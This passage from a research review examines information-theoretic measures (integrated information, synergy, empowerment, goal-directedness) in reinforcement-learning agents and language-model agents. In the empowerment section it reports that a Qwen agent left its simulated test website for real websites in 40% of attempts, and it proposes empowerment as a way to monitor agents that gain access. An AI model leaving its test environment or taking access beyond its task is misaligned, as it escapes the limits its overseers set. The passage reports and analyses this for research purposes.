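Return is the total reward of an episode, with later rewards counting for less. All the correlations are positive, but they pool checkpoints from throughout training. Information and return both rise as a network learns, so these correlations have the same weakness as those along a single lineage of animats. A stricter test would correlate the two across fully trained networks, but four runs per kind of unit are too few for that.

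In both versions of the maze without random moves, no network with less than 5 bits reached the maximum return. The task itself requires remembering only one bit, because an agent can walk right until it observes the junction and then turn. The belief in the 50-step maze has an entropy of 6.67 bits, of which 1 bit is the treasure's direction and 5.67 bits are the agent's position. The networks needed the position because they had to predict discounted reward, which grows from about 1.5 at the start of the corridor to 4 at the junction. Lambrechts and colleagues note that predicting reward generally takes more information than choosing the best action. The 5-bit minimum therefore probably reflects the training method, although it resembles the rising minimum that Joshi and colleagues found for Φ.

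Their most useful control adds irrelevant variables to the world, which drift at random and are observed with noise. During training, the hidden states generally lost information about these variables and gained information about the relevant ones. This is good evidence that training favours useful information rather than just filling the memory. But with four irrelevant variables in the T-maze, the GRU networks still carried more information about them than about the maze, because the irrelevant variables have so much entropy. A high total amount of information would therefore be weak evidence that these agents understood the maze well.

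Unlike R, the measure used by Lambrechts and colleagues does not condition on the current observation, so a network that only copied its input would score above zero. This hardly matters in the T-maze, because the observations reveal little. For a network that tracks everything, conditioning would lower the value from 6.67 to 6.37 bits. Conditioning would matter far more for an agent with a camera.

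They also compare the hidden state with the belief instead of the true state. Suppose a signal points to the correct side 90% of the time and the network remembers the signal perfectly. The network then has 1 bit about the belief, which is either 90% up or 90% down, but only 0.53 bits about where the treasure is. The belief is the fairer standard for the agent, since no memory could do better with the same signal. But it is harder to compute, because it requires an exact model of the world or a good approximation.

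### Synergy in networks that learn several tasks

In *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2024) asked whether networks combine information more when they have more to learn. They calculated how much information pairs of units in one layer carry about the whole next layer. Like Mediano and colleagues, they defined synergy as the information a pair carries together minus the information its more informative unit carries alone. They divided synergy by the total information, so their values are fractions rather than bits.

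The reinforcement learning agents had two hidden layers of ten units and acted in a simulated 3D arena. Objects in front of the agent and at its sides encoded input bits, and the agent had to move forwards or backwards according to a logical rule.

- When agents that had learned an XOR of two bits went on to train on an XOR of three, synergy rose significantly (20 networks, p < 0.01), although they never mastered the second task.
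- When the rule stayed the same and only the distance to the reward grew, synergy did not rise significantly, although the agents learned every version.

As in the block-catching experiments, then, the measure followed what the task required the agent to combine, and it rose without full competence.

In another experiment, recurrent networks trained by supervised learning had to judge which of two stimuli was stronger. Some learned two tasks that used the same input channel, and others learned two that used different channels. When training alternated between the tasks, networks with two channels had more synergy than networks with one (p < 0.0001). When they learned one task after the other, they partly forgot the first and had less synergy.

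Proca and colleagues conclude that synergy supports flexible learning, but their definition of synergy allows a more mundane explanation. Synergy can be positive even if nothing combines the information, as in the earlier case of two unconnected units, and the second definition they tried has the same problem. A network could therefore score higher by passing more separate variables to its next layer without integrating them, and a third input bit and a second channel both add variables.

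They also removed units from small networks that had learned a single logic gate. Removing the most synergistic units did more damage than removing the least synergistic ones, especially for XOR. This supports the view that the networks use the measured synergy. However, this test used networks trained on labelled examples, not the reinforcement learning agents.

### Integrated information during training

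*The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (Pigozzi and Levin, 2026) reports the largest test of an integration measure on reinforcement learning agents. Pigozzi and Levin trained agents in six environments, from balancing a pendulum to surviving in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. They used two learning algorithms and two architectures, with ten runs for each combination of environment, algorithm and architecture. They tested the agents at 21 checkpoints per run, with ten episodes per checkpoint, for a total of 50,400 test episodes.

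Pigozzi and Levin's measure, Φʳ, comes from integrated information decomposition. It adds up the information that the whole system carries about the future of its parts and about its own future, beyond what the parts carry separately. To calculate it for a layer of 64 units, they sort the units into two weakly linked groups, average the activity within each group and analyse the two averages as Gaussian variables. This makes the calculation feasible but discards much of the detail in the layer's activity. For example, if two units in a group always change in opposite directions, their contributions cancel.

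On a scale from −1 to 1, the alignment between the direction in which Φʳ changed and the direction associated with higher reward was 0.86 or higher in three environments, 0.35 and 0.49 in two others, and −0.95 in Crafter. The high scores are less impressive than they look because the calculation compares directions in a plane, where two random directions have an alignment above 0.7 or below −0.7 half the time. Φʳ scored higher than random projections, but not significantly higher than simple measures such as the entropy or average size of the activations.

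Pigozzi and Levin also predicted each run's final reward from its first 20%. Φʳ was a better predictor than any single simple measure in all six environments. Compared with all the simple measures combined, it did worse in four environments, equally well in one and better in one. Adding Φʳ to the combined measures improved the prediction in three. Φʳ therefore seems to contain some extra information about final reward, but it is not the best available predictor. Pigozzi and Levin did not test whether raising Φʳ improves learning.

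A more basic problem with reading Φʳ as the integration of an agent is that one of the two architectures was feed-forward, so its units at one step can affect its units at the next only through the environment. Such a network has a Φ of zero in IIT 3.0, yet the alignment scores of feed-forward and recurrent agents did not differ significantly. At least in the feed-forward agents, Φʳ must reflect patterns in the loop between agent and environment, such as the regular swing of a walking robot's legs.

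*Perspective Latents as an Architectural Condition for Causal Emergence* (2026) reports the opposite trend in agents that learn to predict their input without reward. Learning lowered the total Φʳ in the layer of interest, and most of that Φʳ came from the recurrent architecture. The components of Φʳ changed in different ways, and the whole system's information about its own future went from negative to positive. A rise in Φʳ is therefore not a general sign of learning, and studies need an untrained network as a baseline.

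Even the simplest measure can vary a lot between training runs with the same settings. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured the information between observations and actions in agents that repeatedly chose whether to cooperate. Across 100 such runs, it ranged from 0.000 to 0.918 bits for agents that learned from reward. Sixty-six runs were above 0.6 bits and 16 were below 0.3, so an average over a few runs would describe neither group well. Evolved animats in the same game had almost none, because they cooperated in only 0.3% of rounds, so their actions hardly varied.

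### Probed plans and information that does not decide success

Most researchers who want to know what a trained agent represents use probes instead of these measures. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a network's activations, fitted to predict some feature. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applied linear probes to an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Although the agent has no built-in model of the game, the probes found plans in its recurrent memory, and altering these plans steered its behavior.

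R would be poorly suited to this discovery. A Sokoban player sees the whole board, so its memory cannot add information about the present position, and R for that position is zero. R for the agent's future moves could be close to zero too. If the agent always makes the same moves from a given board, the board determines them, and an observer with unlimited computing power could predict them without looking inside the network. A linear probe has very limited computing power, so it can predict the moves from the memory but fail to predict them from the board. That difference shows that the agent has already done some of the computation, which mutual information does not measure.

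Altering the plan gives stronger evidence than reading it, because a feature can be readable without affecting performance. For example, *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compares systems that plan with a learned model of their environment in a task called PushT. In four of these systems, linear probes explained 89% or 90% of the variance in the state of the world. The systems' success rates nevertheless ranged from 49% to 93%, so something other than the amount of recoverable information must account for the gap.

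*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) combined probes with interventions on learned simulators of games. Linear probes did nearly as well as non-linear ones, and the interventions confirmed that the simulators use the probed features (correlations above 0.95). The simulators were trained to predict what happens next, so finding a representation of the game in them is less surprising than finding plans in an agent trained only on reward.

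### The world-model theorem

*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves, without examining the agent's network, that an agent which can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment. The main condition is that, for every goal in the range, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible policy. If δ is 0.1 and the best policy would succeed 80% of the time, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. The proof also assumes that the agent is deterministic and observes the full state of the environment.

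An example shows why competence can reveal a model. Suppose a door opens on 70% of tries, and an agent can choose between two goals for the next ten tries: the door opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. For k = 6, the chances are 35% and 65%, so with δ = 0.1 the agent has to choose "more than 6". For k = 7, they are 62% and 38%, so it has to choose "at most 7". An experimenter who sees the choice switch between 6 and 7 can infer that the door opens about 70% of the time. More tries per goal make the estimate more precise.

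*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops the assumptions of determinism and full observation and weakens the generality requirement. This brings the theorem closer to real agents, but its condition is still demanding. It may not hold for an agent trained to find one treasure, or for the animats, which evolved for a single task.

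The theorem also concerns a different kind of knowledge from R. The door's 70% is a permanent fact that the agent can store in its weights, while R measures the information the hidden units carry about the present episode, such as whether the door is open now. In a fully visible world, a feed-forward agent could satisfy the original theorem and have an R of zero. Like maximum entropy goal-directedness, the method needs only the agent's choices, so it doesn't show where in the network the model is or what form it takes.

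*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) quantifies knowledge of this permanent kind. In an environment with n states and m actions, an optimal policy without memory has n log m of mutual information with the environment, for a broad class of rewards. This is exactly the length of a full list of the policy's choices. With 10 states and 4 actions, it is 20 bits. Every optimal policy in environments of that size has the same mutual information, so the measure cannot rank them. The result does not yet cover suboptimal policies, for which a measure of competence would be useful.

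### A protocol for R in the T-shaped maze

Researchers can calculate R for a deep reinforcement learning agent in an existing environment, such as the 50-step T-maze. They could use a GRU network like that of Lambrechts and colleagues, which has two recurrent layers of 32 units.

The version without random moves can be misleading, however. Once the trained agent stops exploring, it can experience only two sequences of observations, one for each position of the treasure, so its hidden state at the junction has at most two values. Even if these differ only in the sixth decimal place, R is 1 bit, and this is true even for an untrained network that never finds the treasure. The version in which 30% of moves are random gives more varied episodes, but an exact hidden state can still contain traces that the network cannot use. The experimenter therefore has to decide how small a difference counts,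 and can do so by adding noise.

1. E is the direction of the treasure, which a fair coin decides in each episode. The agent cannot influence it, so the usual doubt about whether an internal state reflects the world or has changed it does not arise. A second signal at the start, such as a colour with no effect on the reward, provides an irrelevant feature for comparison.
2. S is the current observation together with the agent's previous action, because the network receives both as input.
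3. M is the set of 64 recurrent values when the agent first reaches the junction, about 70 steps after the signal. Taking one sample per episode keeps the samples independent. GRU values lie between −1 and 1, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 hides negligible differences. The agent should still find the treasure when its own memory receives the same noise. If it doesn't, the noise is too strong.
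4. The experimenter freezes the weights, records 2,000 episodes and trains a classifier on half of them to predict E from S and M. On the other half, the average of −log₂ q, where q is the probability the classifier gave to the correct direction, estimates the remaining uncertainty. At the junction, S should say nothing about the direction, which a classifier with access to S alone can confirm. The estimate of R is then 1 bit minus the remaining uncertainty. If q is always 0.95, R is about 0.93 bits.
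5. To test for errors, the experimenter assigns each recorded direction to a different episode at random and repeats step 4. The result should be close to zero or slightly negative. Pooling episodes from different stages of training would make this control unreliable, since shuffling can fail when behaviour drifts, as *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* warns.
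6. The experimenter repeats the measurement at about 20 checkpoints, including the untrained network, in at least ten runs. Every checkpoint should also receive the same recorded observations and actions. Otherwise R might rise only because a better agent has different experiences.
7. Finally, the experimenter changes the stored direction and watches which way the agent turns.

A classifier suits this task better than a general estimator because E has only two values. A poor classifier makes R too low, but testing it on new episodes prevents it from making R systematically too high. Both a linear classifier and a small neural network are worth trying, since the linear one would miss a direction encrypted across two units.

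General estimators are more useful when E is continuous, but they often require the experimenter to compress M first. For example, *Enhancing Tactile-based Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control* (2025) used principal component analysis to reduce 256 values to 13, then estimated from 5,000 samples how much information those 13 values carried about the simulator's state. Principal component analysis keeps the combinations of units that vary most, so it may discard a single remembered bit if that bit varies very little.

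In step 7, swapping the entire hidden state between an "up" episode and a "down" episode would almost certainly make a successful agent turn the wrong way, but this would show only that the agent uses its memory. That is already clear, because the junction looks the same in both cases and the agent usually turns correctly. To test whether the agent uses the part of its memory that the classifier found, the experimenter can change only the combination of units that the linear classifier relies on, and compare the effect with that of an equally large change in a random combination. If the first change reverses the turn and the second does not, the agent uses the information that R detected. If neither does, the classifier has probably found a copy of the information that the agent does not use. Changing the stored colour should make no difference to the turn, however high R is for colour.

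## Measurements on language models and language-model agents

An animat's controller ends at its sensors and motors, but a language model has no clear boundary. It is a network that receives a text, divided into words and word fragments called tokens, and gives a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. In a language-model agent, some of the generated text is commands, such as a command to open a web page. The program carries them out and adds the results to the text.

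An experimenter could count any of three things as the agent: the network alone, the network with its text, or the whole system, including its tools and stored files. The measures can give different values for each.

### Where the agent ends

Most language models are transformers, which process each token in a series of layers. Within a layer, units called attention heads fetch information that the network computed for earlier tokens. Information moves up through the layers and forwards through the text, but never back to a lower layer. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022) therefore treats a transformer as a very large feed-forward network, which has a Φ of zero in IIT 3.0.

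Generating text adds a path from the network's output back to its input, because each chosen token becomes part of the next input. This path is narrow, carrying at most 16.6 bits per token with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

Whether this path counts as a loop depends on how the program stores the text and what counts as a unit. One option is to treat the positions in the text as the units and the network as the rule that updates them, like the gates of a Markov brain. If the text only grows, each position influences only later ones, so Φ is zero. If the program instead keeps 1,000 positions and shifts every token along by one to make room, the newest position influences the older ones, which influence the next new token, so Φ can be above zero. A program that stores the whole text but reads only the last 1,000 tokens would write the same output without the loop. If the network's activations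 also count as units, both programs contain a loop, because the same units process every token.

Predictive information has a different problem, which is that a growing text always contains its own earlier version. The predictive information of the network and text together is therefore at least the entropy of everything written so far, and a typewriter would score as high for the same text.

A_m, the autonomy measure that conditions on the environment's recent history, also depends on where the boundary is drawn. If the text is part of the environment, A_m given the full text is zero, because the text determines every activation. If the text is part of the agent, A_m includes the random choices made while generating it. For example, if an agent gives a file one of eight equally likely names and keeps the name in its text, it has 3 bits of A_m from then on, even if the name never matters.

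| What counts as the agent | Φ (IIT 3.0) | Predictive information | A_m, given the environment's full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0 | Reflects the text that successive passes share | 0 |
| Network and text | Depends on how the program stores the text | At least the entropy of the text | Includes randomly chosen tokens |
| Network, text, tools and files | Can rise if the agent rewrites files it has read | Also includes stored files | Also includes random content in files |

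### Why R is zero when the full text is known

R measures what internal states reveal about the world beyond the current sensor readings. If the "sensor reading" of a language model is its full text C, and M is the set of activations, then

R = H(E|C) − H(E|C,M)

The network computes M from C deterministically, and randomness enters only when the program picks a token. R is therefore zero for every feature, layer and model, as it is for a deterministic animat whose whole input history is known.

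Conditioning R on the latest observation alone gives a usable quantity. Suppose an agent reads which of two equally likely servers holds a backup, and forty commands later the latest observation is "done". If the activations still identify the server, R is 1 bit. But the sentence naming the server is still in the text, so counting that bit as memory is like crediting a maze animat with remembering a beacon that stays visible at every wall.

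One remedy is to compare R with the information available in the text. Because the activations depend only on the text, R cannot exceed I(E:C|S), where S is the latest observation. If the text provides 1 bit about the server and the activations at the last token provide 0.6 bits, 60% of the available information has reached those activations. The experimenter can also delete the old text and leave only the agent's notes. R then includes only what the agent wrote down, but it still doesn't distinguish memory in the network from memory in the notes.

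Even a network with an R of zero may have computed something useful from its text. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) tested this on transformers trained to predict symbols from a process with hidden states. When there are three hidden states, an ideal observer's belief about the current state can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and for one process the possible beliefs form a fractal pattern. A linear projection of the activations in the residual stream, the channel to which each layer adds its output, closely reproduced that pattern.

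R given all the symbols is zero, but the network encodes the belief in a form that a weighted sum can recover. The T-maze study measured only how much information about the belief a network carried, whereas this experiment shows how the network arranges that information. Fitting the projection requires the correct beliefs, which nobody can calculate for ordinary text.

### Synergy between attention heads

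In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) looked for parts of language models that combine information. They used models from four families: Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V2 Lite.

1. Each model answered 60 short prompts, ranging from grammar corrections to stories about forgiveness, with 100 tokens per answer.
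2. At every token, the researchers recorded the size of each attention head's output as a single number. For DeepSeek they used "experts", sub-networks that the model switches between.
3. For every pair of heads, they used integrated information decomposition to calculate how much synergy and how much redundancy persisted from one token to the next.
4. They averaged these values for each head, ranked the heads on both, and subtracted one rank from the other.

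In all four families, the middle layers ranked as the most synergistic, and the early and late layers as the most redundant. In Pythia-1B, a model with published checkpoints, this pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually, so it is not a direct result of the architecture.

Disabling heads in order of synergy changed the models' output more than disabling them in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads also lowered scores on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, more than adding noise to random or redundant heads. In another experiment, the researchers trained only half of the heads in a small mathematics model, with five runs per condition. With reinforcement learning, training the synergistic half gave scores about 1.4 standard deviations higher than training a random half and about 5.0 higher than training the redundant half. With supervised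 training, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

These interventions are good evidence that the ranking identifies important heads, but weaker evidence that synergy makes them important, because the synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers and the random heads came from the whole model. Comparing synergistic heads with others in the same layers would separate the effect of synergy from that of depth.

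The definition of synergy is a bigger concern. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, report that the study used the same kind of definition as Mediano and colleagues, which finds synergy even in two unconnected units. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues, who include Rosas, give a different formula, but it has the same problem. Heads whose activity is steady and distinct could therefore rank high even if nothing combines their information.

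The results also depend on where the researchers draw the agent's boundary. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues treat each generated token as a time step, so their measurements include effects that pass through the text. Two heads may appear to influence each other's future because both respond to the same sentence, much as a wall can cause several of an animat's sensors to give the same reading. The researchers acknowledge that a single number per head discards most of what the head computes. They also left out the multilayer perceptrons, which make up a large share of a transformer's parameters.

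Riedl and Rosas suggest that written reasoning moves integration out of the network and into the text. A model that writes down intermediate results can look them up later instead of combining everything in one pass. This conjecture is untested. If it is correct, a reasoning model should have less synergy per pass than an ordinary one, even though it solves harder problems, so a fall in synergy inside the network would not necessarily mean a less capable system.

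*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) discusses the synergistic core as possible evidence about consciousness, because a similar core in the human brain integrates less information under anaesthesia. This comparison is of activity statistics and doesn't show that a language model has a Φ above zero in any version of IIT.

### Whether Φ belongs to the hardware or the program

Li (2025), cited in *Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs* (2026), applied IIT to the activations of language models during theory-of-mind tests, which ask what other people believe or want. Estimating Φ from recorded activations assumes that each state causes the next. But a layer's activations at one token can affect the same layer at the next token only through the chosen token. Most of the statistical relationship between the two comes from the text they share, so an estimate from recordings could be above zero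 even when the network's Φ is zero.

Proponents of IIT have a more basic objection to calculating Φ for a language model. In their theory, Φ is a property of physical things that affect one another, and a program only describes what a computer does. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) argues that a computer would probably break down into many small parts without meaningful causal structure, whatever software it runs. Under IIT, an artificial brain built from silicon could still be conscious if its physical parts affected each other in the right way. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) calls IIT's position a particularly strong form of anti-functionalism, since it implies that even a flawless simulation of a human brain would not be conscious on an ordinary computer.

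The two units that copy each other have a Φ of 1 in IIT 3.0 when they are built as a physical circuit. When a computer simulates them, two memory cells hold their values, and a processor reads and rewrites the cells one after the other. Editing the program so that each unit copies itself lowers the Φ of the simulated network to 0 but doesn't change the chip's wiring.

*Deanthropomorphising NLP* gives three reasons why a transformer cannot be conscious according to IIT: its blocks exchange little information, they are feed-forward, and the hardware is modular. If Φ is a property of the hardware, only the third reason is relevant, because the first two describe the model.

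The objection applies equally to animats, which also run on ordinary computers. Their published Φ values describe a circuit that someone could build, not the computer that ran the experiment.

There is still a good case for measuring the computation when the question is about competence or goals. A trained language model and an untrained copy can run on the same chip, so the chip's wiring could hardly explain why only one of them writes sensible text. Changing an activation also has the same effect on the output on any hardware that runs the program correctly. However, a computation has no single correct description, as the two ways of storing 1,000 tokens showed, so researchers who report Φ for a program need to state which variables they count as units and what they count as a time step.

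### Synergy in groups of agents

The parts of a system can also be whole agents. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten agents play a guessing game in which each agent proposes a whole number and the ten numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents don't know the group's size or one another's guesses, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total swings back and forth around the target.

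Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, agents received only the rules. In the second, each also received a persona with a job, personality and values. In the third, they had personas and were told to think about what the others might do.

One of the measures asks whether a property of the group, V, predicts its own future better than the individual agents do:

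Ψ = I(Vₜ : Vₜ₊₁) − Σᵢ I(Xᵢ,ₜ : Vₜ₊₁)

Here Xᵢ is the behaviour of agent i, and V is the group's error. In a simpler case, two agents each choose 0 or 1 at random, but their choices either always match or always differ within a game. If V is whether they differ, its current value predicts its next value perfectly and neither agent's choice alone predicts it, so Ψ is 1 bit. If both agents instead make the same choice and keep it throughout the game, and V is that choice, each agent's choice also predicts V perfectly, so Ψ is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 bit. Agents that coordinate by doing the same thing can therefore have a negative score.

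After correction for bias, Ψ was above zero in all three conditions. The evidence was strongest in the plain groups (p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶) and weakest in those told to think about others (p = 0.02). Only about 3.5% of individual groups had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. But a combined test over all groups was highly significant, so the result depends on small shifts in many groups rather than on clear cases.

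Riedl also measured how well three agents' guesses together predicted the group's next error. This predictive power was clearly above zero only in groups told to think about others, and the third agent added almost nothing to what the best pair predicted. So the instruction seems to have aligned the agents rather than created synergy among three of them. Success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions.

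Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014 for the interaction). This fits the idea that a group needs both a common aim and different roles, but the evidence is modest because it comes from a regression on one game. Riedl reports similar signs of synergy with three other capable models, while groups of the small Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed to stop oscillating.

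Riedl and Rosas propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if the system has synergy about task outcomes. Such synergy would be a poor measure of coordination by itself, since the plain groups in the guessing game had synergy but little alignment. Riedl cautions that such synergy does not imply sophisticated cognition, and that very simple systems can have it.

### Empowerment

Empowerment is the information that an agent's actions carry about what happens next. It needs no access to the network, which makes it practical for commercial models. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, define effective empowerment as the average of

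I(aₜ : s* | sₜ)

where aₜ is the action, sₜ is the present state and s* is the state at a randomly chosen later step, with nearer steps more likely.

At a crossroads with four exits, an agent that takes each exit equally often can have 2 bits of effective empowerment, while one that always goes north has 0 because its action never varies. The original definition of empowerment uses the mix of actions that gives the highest value, so both agents would have 2 bits. Effective empowerment could therefore be too low for a decisive agent. Song and colleagues reduce this problem by giving agents many different goals. The goal is not part of the state, so a competent agent takes different exits from the same crossroads as its goal changes. Their estimator doesn't use the goals, but how well it measures ability depends on their variety.

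The estimator converts text into lists of numbers and trains networks to match actions with later observations. Song and colleagues checked it on two text-based games in which they could calculate empowerment directly, a small grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The rank correlations between estimated and true values across states were 0.80 to 0.94. The estimates also remained accurate when the same state was described in different words, a variation that caused errors in a method based on counting.

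In both games, empowerment rose and fell with average reward when the researchers changed the model, its memory or its instructions. Removing the instructions to reason before acting, for example, lowered empowerment in the grid world from 0.19 to 0.01 bits. The measurement is sensitive to text outside a single pass because the written reasoning helps make the agent effective.

The results were less consistent in more realistic settings. In WebArena, a set of simulated websites, empowerment correlated strongly with reward on three of four sites, but Song and colleagues tested only four models. In τ-bench, where agents handle customer requests with software tools, it ranked three sizes of Qwen2.5 correctly on airline tasks. Three cases show how it can fail:

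- On the shopping site, there was no clear relationship with reward. The difficulty may have been reasoning about prices, rather than reaching the right page.
- On the simulated Reddit site, a Qwen model left the test environment for real websites in 40% of its attempts. This raised its empowerment without helping it do the tasks.
- On τ-bench's retail tasks, where every model succeeded less than 10% of the time, smaller models had higher empowerment because they invented invalid commands and received many different error messages.

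The failures suggest that empowerment measures influence over what happens next, whether or not that influence serves the task. This could be useful for monitoring. When Song and colleagues hid a site's login details on another page, estimated empowerment averaged 0.268 bits for entering valid details and −0.094 bits for entering invalid ones. True values cannot be negative on average, so the estimator's error is large compared with some of these differences. But the measure identified when an agent gained more access, although nobody had listed logging in as an event to watch for.

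### Goal-directedness as an outside test

If a measure correlates with reward, it might reflect what an agent can do or how fully it applies its abilities to the goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score)

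Suppose random choices produce a tower 15 cm high. A model that can build an 18 cm tower but builds a 17 cm one has a goal-directedness of 0.67. A weaker model that can reach only 16.5 cm, and builds a tower that high, has a goal-directedness of 1.

In spring 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as agents that stacked up to five blocks. The agents could measure the blocks' heights only imprecisely. The researchers estimated each model's abilities from separate subtasks, such as finding the height of one block, and then simulated the score the model would achieve if it used those abilities fully.

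Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. The models' ranking by goal-directedness was roughly the same across tasks and differed from their ranking by performance. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

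The method assumes that models make a full effort on the subtasks. If a model doesn't, the method underestimates its abilities and overestimates its goal-directedness. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. A model trained to keep its answers short might be pursuing that aim when it stops measuring.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combine behavioural tests with probes of the network. Their agent, based on the open model GPT-OSS-20B, moved through grids to a goal square. Rotating or reflecting a grid did not significantly change its performance, which suggests that it responded to the layout of the task rather than to superficial details. However, a key with no use distracted the agent, which picked it up in 17% of attempts and made 75% of its mistaken moves towards it.

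The probes recovered a rough map of the grid from the activations, including the positions of the agent and the goal. The activations contained more about the layout and later moves before the model wrote out its reasoning, and more about the next move afterwards. One explanation is that the plan was by then in the text, as Riedl and Rosas's conjecture would predict. R for the agent's position or the goal would be zero throughout, as with the Sokoban player.

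None of these studies compares Φ, R, synergy or empowerment with a goal-directedness score that corrects for ability. Everitt and colleagues' block tasks would suit this comparison, because an experimenter could check whether a measure tracks the models' abilities or how fully they use them. Empowerment over the positions of the blocks might be a poor measure of use. The most common sign that a model was not making full use of its abilities was that it took too few measurements, and measuring a block again doesn't move anything, so it adds nothing directly to this kind of empowerment.
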